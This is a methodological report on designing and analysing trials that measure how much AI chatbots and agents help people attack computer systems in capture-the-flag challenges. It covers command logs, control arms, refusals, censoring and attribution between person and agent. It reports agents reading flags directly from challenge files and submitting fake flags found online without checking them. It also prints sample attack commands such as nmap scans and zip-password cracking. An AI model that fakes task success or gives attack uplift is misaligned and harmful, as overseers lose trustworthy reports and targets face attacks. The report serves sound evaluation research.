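The `nmap` command is an exact copy of the suggestion, so its similarity is 1. It ran six seconds after the reply ended. The participant added five characters, `:8080`, to the `curl` command. The edited command is 32 characters long, so its similarity is 1 − 5/32, or 0.84.

The edit is more informative than the score. The AI had assumed that the website used the standard port, but the scan presumably showed that it was on port 8080, and the participant corrected the command. This is good evidence that the participant read the scan's output and understood at least part of the `curl` command. The chat alone would show only a suggestion followed 48 seconds later by a pasted result, which looks like copying.

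Analysts should record which part of a command changed by separating the tool, options and arguments, as EDURange does. Filling in an address that the AI left blank is different from correcting a mistake, although both might change the same number of characters. Analysts can label each command as exact, edited or unmatched, then review a sample of the edited ones by hand.

If the chat server's clock were ten seconds fast, reply 41 would appear to end after the `nmap` command, and a program that searched only earlier replies would miss the match.

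Some matches between participants' commands and the AI's earlier replies are coincidences. Almost everyone types `ls -la`, whether or not an AI suggests it. To estimate how common this is, researchers can compare the control arm's commands with the AI's replies to the other arm on the same task. If 40% of commands in the AI arm match an earlier reply, and 15% of commands in the control arm match replies those participants never saw, then roughly 15 of the 40 points may be coincidence. Researchers should also exclude commands that the participant had typed or pasted into the chat before the AI repeated them.

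The command log shows only the line that starts a program written by the AI, so the researchers also need to save new and changed files, as the tutor's file monitor does, and compare their contents with the AI's replies.

### Recording the control arm's help

Participants without AI also look for help, mostly on the web. If researchers record only the chats, they can trace many of the AI arm's commands to an outside source but none of the control arm's. A control participant who copied a command from a forum would seem to have written it without help, and the control arm would appear more skilled than it was.

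Researchers should record web searches in both arms, since people with an AI assistant use search engines too. A list of visited domains, like the one Lazarov and colleagues collect, isn't enough for matching text. Researchers also need the search terms, each page's address, a saved copy of its contents, and the times when the participant opened and left it. The easiest way to collect these is to give every participant the same monitored browser inside the sandbox.

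Even when web pages and AI replies are recorded equally, they are hard to compare directly. A tutorial with 40 commands is more likely to match a participant's command by chance than an AI reply with two, so researchers should estimate coincidental matches separately for each source. They can do this by comparing each participant's commands with pages that only other people opened.

Latency differs between the sources as well. A chat reply appears at a known time, but a participant may open a tutorial, read something else and return to it ten minutes later. The browser should therefore record which tab is in front. Even then, researchers shouldn't interpret a shorter latency in the AI arm as less careful reading, because participants who use a long web page also need time to find the command.

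Search engines can also expose the control arm to AI, because many now show AI-written answers above the ordinary results. Researchers should block these answers for the control arm, or at least record them, and decide before the trial how to handle participants who see one. Browser monitoring won't detect chatbot use on a phone, so a trial with strict rules about AI should take place in a supervised room.

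## The RAND trial of AI help for would-be attackers

The trial by Aguirre and colleagues at the research organisation RAND had a control arm, unlike the two studies of AI conversations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned it to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert attackers. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and RAND published the results in May 2026.

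The 157 participants were either novices or what RAND calls technical participants, who knew more about computers and in a few cases had a background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants could use AI and half could not. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People used them as chatbots and had eight hours for the challenges, according to Sperisen and colleagues.

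The trial had three challenges, each an attack chain (a series of steps leading to a complete break-in). The challenges involved working with networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Participants answered questions along the way, so the researchers could see how far each person got.

The published results cover individual questions, completion times and refusals by the AI, so the team must have recorded at least these. It is unclear from RAND's summary whether the team also logged shell commands. The team recommends that researchers develop tools to collect and analyse data for uplift trials, and command loggers like Masaryk University's could collect some of that data.

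### Completion, speed and refusals

| Estimated effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Increase in the share who finished the easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |
| Speed of finishers with AI, relative to finishers without | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |

The effects on completing the chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation suggests how wide they are. If each skill tier had 39 people in each arm, and 30% of the novices without AI finished the easiest chain, the 95% interval for the novices' uplift would run from about −3 to +39 percentage points. If 60% of the technical participants without AI finished, their interval would run from about −16 to +26 points.

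The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is even weaker, and RAND rightly describes it as limited. The two uplifts differ by 13 points, and on the same assumptions the interval for that difference runs from −17 to +43.

A tier of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an uplift only if the true effect is about 30 points. An 18-point effect would matter a great deal if real, so the lack of statistical significance is not a good reason to dismiss it.

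The two harder chains are less informative because almost nobody in either arm finished them. Even if none of 78 people finish a task, the true completion rate could be almost 4%. Low completion also affected the biology trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks with or without AI. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did.

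Active Site, which ran the trial, expresses some confidence in its article *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that there was no large effect. This is right if "large" means 20 more successes in every 100 people, because the interval for the difference between the two completion rates runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points. But the interval for their ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled a very low rate. If thousands of people attempt an attack, doubling a low success rate could do a lot of harm.

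Half of the AI arm in the RAND trial encountered refusals, and 40% of those people (about 16) had to follow up three or more times. The team concludes that the refusals made participants less efficient, which seems likely. But comparing people who met refusals with people who didn't would be a poor way to measure this effect. Someone who never gets as far as needing attack code has less reason to ask for it, so the people who met refusals may have been more successful to begin with.

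Researchers could measure the effect of refusals by randomly giving some participants a version of the model without safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous answers), but gave them to everyone in the AI arm. The RAND trial probably understates how much the same models would have helped without refusals.

The results also apply only to the chatbots of 2025. Sperisen and colleagues found that AI agents later solved the same challenges in under an hour. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network on their own. Such rapid change is a general problem for uplift trials, and it was among the difficulties that came up when Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run them.

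### Comparing only the people who finish

RAND's speed figures compare participants who finished with AI to those who finished without it. This comparison can mislead because AI may change who finishes. In the invented trial below, each arm has 50 people and a limit of 240 minutes, and random assignment gives both arms the same mix of skills.

| | Control arm | AI arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten most skilled people | finish at 100 min | finish at 50 min |
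| Ten people who need help | do not finish | finish at 180 min |
| Other 30 people | do not finish | do not finish |
| Finishers' mean time | 100 min | 115 min |
| Mean time with non-finishers counted at 240 min | 212 min | 190 min |

The AI made the ten most skilled people twice as fast, enabled ten others to finish, and slowed nobody down. Yet the mean time among finishers was 115 minutes in the AI arm and 100 in the control arm, because the AI arm's average includes ten slow finishers whose counterparts in the control arm didn't finish and so weren't counted.

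The last row includes everyone. In the control arm, ten people at 100 minutes and 40 at 240 give a mean of 212. In the AI arm, the mean is 190, a saving of 22 minutes per person. The most skilled people account for 10 of those minutes and the newly successful ones for the other 12. In a real trial, researchers couldn't divide the saving like this, because finishing times overlap and nobody knows which people in the AI arm would have finished without AI.

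The bias can also make AI look better than it is. Suppose the ten most skilled people still take 100 minutes with AI, while ten others finish in 20 by pasting in a suggestion that happens to work. The AI arm's finishers then average 60 minutes, 1.7 times as fast as the control arm's, even though AI has not sped up anyone who could already do the task.

RAND's figure of 2.2 for novices could therefore be too low or too high. If AI access really enabled many more novices to finish, the two groups of finishers differ in more than their access to AI. The figure of 1.4 for technical participants may come from a fairer comparison, since AI seems to have had less effect on how many of them finished.

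Any process measure, such as errors, dead ends or commands per flag, has this problem if it is calculated only for finishers. Researchers can't sensibly estimate how many commands a non-finisher would have needed. They could instead count every participant's commands or errors during a fixed period, such as the first hour.

### People who run out of time or quit

If someone has not finished when the session ends at 240 minutes, their time is censored, meaning the researchers know only that the person would have needed more than 240 minutes. Counting each censored time as 240 and averaging all the times gives the restricted mean, the average time until people finish or reach the limit. It does not estimate how long people would take on average without a limit.

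The restricted mean depends on the limit. If the invented trial had stopped at 120 minutes, the means would have been 116 and 106, a saving of 10 minutes instead of 22. The trial would have recorded the ten people who finished at 180 minutes the same way as the people who never finished. Researchers should therefore choose the limit before they see the results.

Quitting is harder to handle than running out of time. The usual method for censored times is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of people who have not finished by each moment. Whenever someone finishes, the previous share is multiplied by the fraction of people still working who did not finish at that moment. People who have left are no longer counted among those still working, and the method assumes they would have done as well as those who stayed.

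Suppose 20 of the 40 non-finishers in the control arm quit at minute 60 because they are stuck. When the ten skilled people finish at minute 100, only 30 people are still working. The completion rate on the curve is then 33% instead of 20%, and the control arm's restricted mean falls from 212 to 193 minutes. If nobody quits in the AI arm, its mean stays at 190 minutes, so the estimated benefit of the AI shrinks from 22 minutes to 3.

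If people who quit can't come back, they did not finish within the limit, so the researchers should count them at 240 minutes. But a person who left because the sandbox crashed might well have finished otherwise. A command log stops in both cases, so it should also record why each person left.

In their main analysis, Hong and colleagues counted people who left early as not having completed the tasks. On one task, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the control arm succeeded (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Excluding the others made the difference statistically significant, though it may not have caused much bias, because the arms lost similar numbers of people (13 and 12).

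*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends intention-to-treat as the main analysis, which means analysing everyone in the arm to which they were assigned. This estimates the effect of offering people AI, including those who hardly use it. That seems the right choice for a trial about would-be attackers, who won't all use the AI well either.

### Later stages

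The same problem gets worse in an attack chain, because only people who finish one stage can attempt the next. Suppose the invented trial has a second stage. Of the ten most skilled people, 8 complete it in the control arm and 9 in the AI arm. Of the ten people who finished the first stage only because of the AI, 3 complete the second.

| | Control arm | AI arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People assigned | 50 | 50 |
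| Reach the second stage | 10 | 20 |
| Complete the second stage | 8 | 12 |
| Completion rate among people who reached it | 80% | 60% |
| Completion rate among everyone assigned | 16% | 24% |

AI helped one more skilled person complete the second stage, and it also brought in less skilled people who would otherwise never have reached that stage. Their inclusion makes AI appear to have lowered the completion rate by 20 points among those who reached the stage. They would also make the AI arm's logs look worse, because they would probably make more errors and spend longer in dead ends than the skilled people.

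If one limit covers both stages, the time left for the second stage also differs. A skilled person has 190 minutes left in the AI arm and 140 in the control arm, while someone who finished the first stage at 180 minutes has 60.

The last row is a fair comparison, but it combines the AI's effects on both stages. The extra 8 points could come entirely from getting more people through the first stage. To isolate the AI's effect on the second stage, researchers would need to compare the ten skilled people in the AI arm with their counterparts in the control arm, but they don't know who those ten are.

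They can work out limits if they assume that AI never prevents anyone from finishing the first stage. The AI arm's 20 people then include the ten who would have finished it without AI. At best, all ten are among the 12 who completed the second stage. At worst, the other ten people all completed it, so only two of these ten did. Their completion rate is therefore between 20% and 100%, compared with 80% in the control arm. AI might have lowered the rate by as much as 60 percentage points or raised it by as much as 20, and a more detailed command log would not narrow that range without further assumptions.

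Hong and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Their participants could attempt one task only after succeeding at another, so the researchers could not cleanly separate AI's effect on the later task from its effect on who reached it. However, participants who had failed a preliminary exercise could move on after ten days.

A cyber trial could measure AI's effect on the second stage by letting everyone start it with a fresh time limit. But some people would start without having learned what the first stage teaches, which might make them more dependent on the AI than a real attacker who had reached the second stage.

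### Explanations for the early gains

In the RAND trial, AI helped novices most on the first questions of the chains, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think the AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than improving how they executed every task. Consistent with this, they recommend that AI companies avoid enabling new attackers and that security teams expect attackers who use AI to be more persistent.

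But an equal improvement in execution at every step could produce the same pattern. Suppose people must answer each question before attempting the next, and AI raises their chance of answering any question they reach from 40% to 55%.

| Question | Answered without AI | Answered with AI | Difference | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.0% | 55.0% | 15.0 points | 1.4 |
| 2 | 16.0% | 30.3% | 14.3 points | 1.9 |
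| 3 | 6.4% | 16.6% | 10.2 points | 2.6 |
| 4 | 2.6% | 9.2% | 6.6 points | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.0 points | 4.9 |

The AI helps as much with the fifth question as with the first, but the difference in percentage points between the arms is largest on the first and shrinks because few people in either arm get as far as the fifth. The ratio between the arms grows over the same five questions. A real chain of questions would be less regular, but this could still explain RAND's finding.

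Early questions may also ask for facts that a chatbot can supply directly, such as the usual port for a service, while later steps may look more like an attack and prompt more refusals. People in the control arm may have been disappointed not to get AI and given up sooner, in which case part of the measured uplift reflects their discouragement rather than help from the AI. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests offering the control group AI after the study for fairness, which might also reduce the disappointment if participants know about it from the start.

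Detailed records could help to distinguish these explanations:

| Explanation | Pattern in the records |
| --- | --- |
| AI taught basic skills | people later enter correct commands that no AI reply contained |
| AI kept people going | people with AI continue after more failed attempts |
| AI supplied the answers | correct answers follow AI replies, with no commands in between |
| Refusals limited later help | the share of requests refused rises along the chain |
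| People ran out of time | many are still reaching milestones when the session ends |

The third pattern is probably the easiest to interpret. If most correct answers to the first question came within a minute of an AI reply that contained them, and the person had not interacted with the target, we would not need skill or motivation to explain the gain. Checking this requires synchronized timestamps across the platform events, the command log and the chats.

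Evidence that people learned basic skills is harder to interpret. A correct command that appears in no AI reply may have come from a web page or earlier experience. The number of such commands in the control arm gives a baseline, but the researchers must count them over the same period for everyone assigned, including people who quit.

The number of failed attempts may be a poor measure of motivation. Someone with AI may make more of them because each takes only a few seconds to paste, even if they are no more determined than someone without AI. Active time might be a better measure, but only if the researchers also record web use. A short questionnaire on motivation after the first question could help if both arms fill it in.

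Refusal rates also have a selection problem, because the people who reach later questions are not the same group as those who attempted the first. The researchers could test whether the models refuse requests about later questions more often, regardless of who asks, by sending the same models a fixed set of requests for each question and repeating each request several times.

A stronger and more direct test of the onboarding explanation would vary when people have AI. Researchers could randomly assign participants to have AI for only the first half of the chain, only the second half, both halves or neither. Everyone would start the second half from the same checkpoint. If AI taught people lasting skills or gave them lasting motivation, those who had it only in the first half should do better in the second half than those who never had it. If AI mainly improved execution, having it in the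 second half should matter more. This design can't separate skill from motivation on its own, and it would need many more than 157 people.

### Intermediate causes

Mediation analysis tries to divide an effect into parts that work through different intermediate causes. For example, AI access might make people work for longer, which might make them more likely to capture the flag. Persistence would then be a mediator. Command logs seem well suited to this analysis because they contain so many possible mediators. However, random assignment only makes the arms comparable before the trial starts, so comparisons between people who persist and people who quit can still be confounded.

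In this invented trial, each arm has 50 experienced people and 50 novices. The AI's advice raises everyone's chance of success by 10 percentage points. It also keeps novices working until the end of the session, but the extra time doesn't raise their chance of success any further.

| | Control arm | AI arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced people | all stay to the end, 20 of 50 succeed | all stay to the end, 25 of 50 succeed |
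| Novices | all leave early, 5 of 50 succeed | all stay to the end, 10 of 50 succeed |
| Everyone | 25% succeed | 35% succeed |

An analyst who doesn't know how experienced the participants are might compare only those who stayed to the end. Of these, 40% succeeded in the control arm and 35% in the AI arm, so the AI's advice seems to have lowered the success rate by 5 points. In the control arm, the success rate was 30 points higher among participants who stayed than among those who left. Since AI raised the share who stayed from half to all, the analyst would attribute a gain of 15 points, half of that difference, to persistence.

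The advice contributed all 10 points, and persistence contributed none. People who stayed in the control arm did better because they were more experienced. The analysis gets both parts wrong, but it looks convincing because they add up to the correct total.

The usual remedy is to measure experience before the trial and adjust for it. This wouldn't work here because no novices in the control arm stayed to the end, so the novices who had AI can't be compared with novices who didn't. Adjustment may work better in other trials, but only for differences the researchers measured.

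*Principles and Guidelines* recommends recording active and idle time, and reporting outcomes both with and without controls for time. As the example shows, the results with those controls don't estimate AI's effect, because AI can change how long people work. It is safer to report AI's effects on success and on active time as two separate results, because randomisation supports both.

To test whether persistence matters, researchers would have to change it, for example by paying randomly chosen participants in each arm to stay until the end. If AI helps mainly by keeping people going, the uplift should be smaller among paid participants, because those without AI would stay too.

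Usage data can mislead in the same way. Within the AI arm of the biology trial, how much people used the models did not predict success on the one task that Hong and colleagues tested. They suggest this is evidence against a simple relationship in which more AI use brings better results. However, people who are stuck ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit. A trial could test for this by randomly assigning participants different message limits.

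### Fixing the analysis in advance

A command log can produce dozens of measures, and some will differ between the arms by chance. If AI has no effect and researchers test 20 independent measures at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant. RAND's results cover three chains and at least two skill tiers, so there are at least six comparisons of completion alone. With six independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26%. The largest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too large, so a repeat of the trial might well find an effect smaller than 18 points for novices on the easiest chain.

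The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 measures, a result would need a p-value below 0.0025 instead of the usual 0.05, and the trial would need about 1.9 times as many people to have the same chance of detecting a given effect. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which requires about 1.7 times as many people as 0.05 does.

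The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary for process data because the measures are correlated. For example, someone with long idle gaps will usually enter few commands per minute. Researchers can account for this by shuffling the arm labels 1,000 times and recording the smallest p-value among the 20 measures each time. If the smallest p-value in the real data is lower than 95% of those from the shuffles, it is significant at the 5% level after correcting for all 20 measures.

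Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm was ahead on 21. This is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because the same people appear at every step and those who reach a late step have usually completed the earlier ones. The researchers therefore modeled how far each person got on each task, and estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

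The best protection is to choose one main outcome beforehand and treat the rest as secondary. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began. They registered a full analysis plan later, but both the plan and the analysis code were finished before the analysts knew who was in which arm. After the trial, they relaxed the criterion for success on one task. They still didn't know the assignments, so they could not have chosen the new criterion to favour the AI.

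A plan for command logs has to be more detailed than one for flags. It should state when the clock starts, how long a gap counts as idle, what counts as a dead end, and how to treat people who quit or whose logs are incomplete. Three possible idle thresholds, two definitions of a dead end and two ways to treat breaks already give 12 versions of the same measure. An analyst could try all 12 and report the best one without thinking of them as separate tests. The team can write the code using pilot data, then check that it works by running it on the real logs with the arm labels hidden.

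Researchers can still explore the records afterwards, as long as they say which analyses they hadn't planned. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the biology trial. The original data suggested that 56 people in the AI arm had completed a planning step that required only a computer. Only 12 went on to finish the task, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. The reanalysis used participants' notebooks to check which plan each person had followed in their last attempt. Only 29 had followed one that could have worked, and the transcripts showed that the AI had often given wrong advice. The success rate at the practical step could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). But the 29 may have been more capable than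 the others, so the people who followed a bad plan might have done worse than 41% even with a good one.

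## When an AI agent runs the commands

Participants in the RAND trial used AI as a chatbot, so they had to type or paste every command themselves. An AI agent runs commands, reads the output and chooses the next step. The person may type one instruction and then watch. The command log of such a session mostly records what the agent did, so researchers need other records to find out what the person contributed.

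### Three levels of autonomy at CSAW

The rules of the 2025 CSAW competitions, organised by Xi and colleagues, defined three levels of autonomy and the evidence required for each. The evidence included agent trajectories, which are ordered records of an agent's messages, tool calls and outputs.

| Level | Who chooses the next step | Who runs commands | Required evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
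| Human in the loop | person and AI | person | full conversation logs, short report |
| Autonomous | agent | agent | unedited trajectories, the agent's code and data |
| Hybrid | person and agent, with clear handovers | both | conversation logs, trajectories and code |

At the autonomous level, people could start, stop and watch an agent, but they could not change its prompts or enter commands while it worked.

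The competitions had three tracks:

| Track | Teams | People | Challenges | Time allowed | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-class, for beginners | 18 | 29 | 5 | five weeks | agents |
| Standard | 75 | 265 | 16 | ten days | free choice |
| Expert | 2 | 5 | 50 | three months | agents |

Only the standard track allows a comparison between levels. Of its 75 registered teams, 38 took part and 22 solved at least one challenge with valid evidence.

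| Level | Teams | Mean challenges solved | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human in the loop | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The paper's counts for individual challenges add up to 54 solves for the human-in-the-loop teams, or 3.2 per team instead of 2.7. The gap is large either way, but Xi and colleagues warn against attributing it to autonomy, since people with more security experience and engineering skill were probably more likely to build agents. Teams also had an incentive to build them, because well-documented autonomous systems could earn a bonus of up to 25%, even if they solved nothing.

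The comparison also leaves out the 16 teams that took part but had no valid solve. If three of them had tried autonomous agents, the average for that level would fall from 5.5 to 2.2.

The evidence on particular kinds of challenge is even weaker. The autonomous teams solved none of the three reverse engineering challenges, and the hybrid teams averaged 44%, or four solves out of a possible nine. The paper suggests that human guidance helps with unfamiliar programs, which is plausible, but these numbers are too small to be strong evidence for it.

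A team's level doesn't show whether the person or the AI led the work. GPT-5.2 labelled 48 human-in-the-loop conversations, classifying 29 as led by the AI and only one as led by the person. The 29 AI-led conversations averaged fewer than two exchanges each. So people often ran commands that an AI had planned, and a command log would record them all as the person's. About a fifth of the human-in-the-loop teams also used Cursor, a code editor whose AI can run commands itself.

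### Tracing a flag to its source

The organisers included the correct flags in the standard track's challenge files so that teams could check their answers. An agent could therefore read a flag without attacking anything. In the in-class track, 14 of the 18 teams built safeguards into their agents, such as blocking direct reads of the flag.

Reviewers followed each solution from the reasoning to the commands and their output, and gave no score for a flag that appeared without these steps. They rejected two submissions in 2024 and six in 2025. Some contained a flag that someone had typed into the code. Others broke the rule against human help during an autonomous run. On a web challenge called "lost pyramid", a person wrote a prompt that listed two weaknesses in the site and described how to use the server's public key to forge a login token. The agent then fetched the key and forged the token.

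The agent issued every command in that run while following the person's plan. Researchers running an uplift trial have no reason to ban such hints, since real attackers would give them too. But researchers need to save every prompt with a timestamp, or they will credit the agent with the person's knowledge.

People can also give an agent knowledge before it runs its first command. One expert team gave its agent a checklist for each type of challenge, modelled on how experienced competitors work. Researchers therefore need to keep the agent's standing instructions and code as well as its trajectory.

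### RAND's challenges without the participants

In a June 2026 follow-up to the RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, whereas almost none of the trial's participants had finished the harder ones in eight hours. Model fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process hung.

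The team concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is probably close to the truth, but researchers operated the agent, and no novices took part. A novice may not manage the installation, or may struggle to tell a hung process from a slow scan and either wait for an hour or stop a command that was about to succeed. It is unknown whether novices would notice if the agent reported success without a real flag, or whether they would learn anything from watching.

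A trial of novices with agents could be small if only completion mattered. If nine of ten people finished with an agent and one of ten finished without it, the p-value would be about 0.001. But if nearly everyone in the AI arm finishes, flags no longer distinguish those participants from one another, and the interesting differences are in the process data.

Researchers could measure the person's contribution by adding runs in which the agent gets a participant's first prompt and no further help. At RAND's prices, a hundred runs through all the challenges would cost less than $2,000. If the agent finished 80% of the time alone and 90% with a novice, the novice's later help would have added about 10 percentage points. The difference could be negative if novices tend to interrupt approaches that would have worked.

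In the follow-up, one model found and used the progress that a different model had made on the same target. Its log would show a late milestone without the earlier ones, and its time would be too short, so researchers need to rebuild the sandbox before every run.

### One novice and 29 earlier competitors

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes how one person learned to work with an agent over almost a year. She was one of the paper's two authors, a computer science student with about six years of experience running computer systems but none in CTFs. She used CAI, an open-source framework in which language models operate security tools, mostly with Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7.

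After practising on other challenges, she attempted five from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge and solved four. The comparison figures come from a survey of 29 people who had tried the same competition.

| Challenge | Student's hours | Others' mean hours | Student's attempts | Others' mean attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CorpoFeed | 7 | 1.8 | 19 | 4.4 |
| Cyber-Gateway | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 |
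| Nokia | 1 | 2.3 | 5 | 2.7 |
| KDF_Dream | 10 (unsolved) | 3.3 | 20 | 2.3 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | 4 | 7.7 | 10 | 5.0 |

The paper emphasises that the student spent less time per attempt than the average competitor on every challenge, and suggests that agents may help people learn strategy by letting them explore many approaches quickly. But the study defines an attempt as a strategy that failed. On CorpoFeed the student took almost four times as long as the others, yet she failed so often that her time per attempt was 22 minutes, compared with their 55. It is also unclear how many of the 19 strategies were hers and how many the agent's.

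The other competitors are not a control group. They volunteered for the survey and reported their times from memory, and only 4 to 18 of them had tried each challenge. More than two thirds had already used AI for security testing. On 60-seconds-to-flag, the student's time was in the middle of the group's, and most of her apparent advantage comes from one person who reported 18 hours.

On CorpoFeed, the agent couldn't operate the debugger properly, so the student had to calculate a memory offset by hand. A step like this may decide whether an attack works, but it would be one line among hundreds in a log that doesn't separate the person's commands from the agent's.

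### Evidence from whole platforms

Much larger datasets come from companies and universities that run competitions. Hack The Box, which sells security training, ran the 72-hour NeuroGrid competition in November 2025. Its briefing *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams on the same 36 challenges. It reports that 87 of the AI teams (72.5%, though the briefing prints 73.3%) and 441 of the human-only teams (46%) solved at least one challenge.

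Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams. It divided the AI teams' rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge and averaged the ratios, which gives great weight to challenges that few human teams solved. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 5% of the time, and human teams solve them 20% and 0.5% of the time. The ratios are 2 and 10, which average 6, although the AI teams' average rate is only 2.2 times as high. Among NeuroGrid teams with at least one solve, the average rates were 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7. Including teams with no solves lowers the rates to about 20% and 7% and raises the ratio to 2.7.

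The claims about elite teams are based on much less data. The finding that elite AI teams were about four times as fast comes from the top 5% of 120 teams, which is only six teams. Among all teams that solved challenges, AI teams were 43% faster according to the briefing, but marginally slower on average according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, but there were 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams, and the best team in the larger group would tend to do better even if AI made no difference.

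Above all, teams chose which contest to enter, and people who can already set up an agent differ from those who can't. The briefing also advises spending more on training, which suits the company's business.

The term "AI team" also covers very different divisions of labour between humans and agents. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes finishing fifth among the AI teams in a purely supervisory role, launching agents, watching them and encouraging them when they gave up. But the same account lists a more interactive phase that produced five of the solves. The traces of two solved challenges are missing.

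For its 2026 business competition, Hack The Box gave agents designated accounts. This is an easy way to attribute flags, because each flag an agent submits is recorded under the agent's name. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 agent accounts in 54 teams, of which 46 were active, and attributes 4.2% of the flags to them. Agents may have found a larger share, because a person can submit an agent's flag from their own account. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had agents, but the company acknowledges that this doesn't prove agents improved performance. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, observes that the teams that brought agents were the ones that needed help least.

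Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab, which runs picoCTF, has six years of platform events. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median time to the first solve of a hard challenge fell to 5 minutes in 2026, from between 40 and 340 minutes in the previous five years. This figure depends on the fastest team for each challenge, so a few teams with good agents could have caused the whole drop. The share of participants solving hard challenges rose from 5–7% to more than 18%, which is better evidence of a broad change.

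Kearns and colleagues argue that easier challenges, leaked flags or more talented competitors can't explain the pattern. AI is the most likely cause, but the platform doesn't record which tools people use on their own computers. Its logs therefore can't show how much of the change came from AI or which solves involved an agent.

In a preliminary finding from the same paper, some accounts submitted wrong flags faster than a person could type them. Several participants told CyLab that their agents had found fake flags on outside websites and submitted them without any check. Some of these participants were contesting a disqualification, saying they hadn't meant to cheat. The platform events record the wrong answers as the participants' own, though the participants may never have seen them.

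### Commands that a shell logger misses

Many agents start a new, non-interactive shell for each command, with a line such as `bash -c "nmap 10.0.0.5"`. Masaryk University's logger misses these commands because `PS0` works only in interactive shells. It also misses single commands that an agent running on the participant's laptop sends to the sandbox over SSH.

Other agents type into an interactive terminal, so the logger records their commands under the participant's account, as if the participant had entered them. If participants choose their own agents, one trial could contain both errors, making half the AI arm appear idle and the other half extraordinarily busy.

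Process-execution auditing catches commands from both kinds of agent. Each record can include the user account, a process number and the number of the parent process, which started the program. An analyst can use the parent numbers to trace a command back to its source. If the agent's program started the shell that launched `nmap`, the agent ran it. If the shell came from the participant's own login, the participant probably did. Giving the agent a separate user account makes this easier, because the account name then appears in each record.

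Auditing can't show what happens inside a Python script or why the agent ran it. The agent's trajectory contains the reasons and the output, but the agent's software writes that file, and a participant could edit or lose it. Researchers should collect both the audit log and the trajectory and compare them. If a program the agent started appears only in the audit log, the trajectory is probably incomplete.

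### A record of who did what

To separate the person's work from the agent's, a command record needs four fields in addition to the usual time, machine, folder and text:

- **Actor:** the person or the agent, with a number for each agent if several are running.
- **Parent prompt:** the number of the human message that the agent was working on.
- **Approval:** whether the person approved, edited or refused the command, and after how long, or whether the software approved it automatically.
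- **Exit status:** the program's return code, which is normally 0 if it met no error.

In this invented session, the flag is inside a locked archive on a practice website. At 10:00:00 the participant enters prompt 1, "Find the flag on 10.0.0.5." They approve the first command and then turn on automatic approval.

| Time | Actor | Command | Prompt | Approval | Exit status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
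| 10:00:12 | agent | `nmap -sV 10.0.0.5` | 1 | person, 4 s | 0 |
| 10:00:40 | agent | `curl -f http://10.0.0.5/admin` | 1 | automatic | 22 |
| 10:00:43 | agent | `curl -f http://10.0.0.5/files` | 1 | automatic | 22 |
| 10:00:47 | agent | `curl -fO http://10.0.0.5/backup.zip` | 1 | automatic | 0 |
| 10:00:55 | agent | `fcrackzip -b -u backup.zip` | 1 | automatic | 130 |
| 10:14:20 | person | `head words.txt` | none | none | 0 |
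| 10:15:06 | agent | `fcrackzip -D -p words.txt -u backup.zip` | 2 | automatic | 0 |
| 10:15:31 | agent | `unzip -P sunrise backup.zip` | 2 | automatic | 0 |
| 10:15:40 | agent | `cat flag.txt` | 2 | automatic | 0 |

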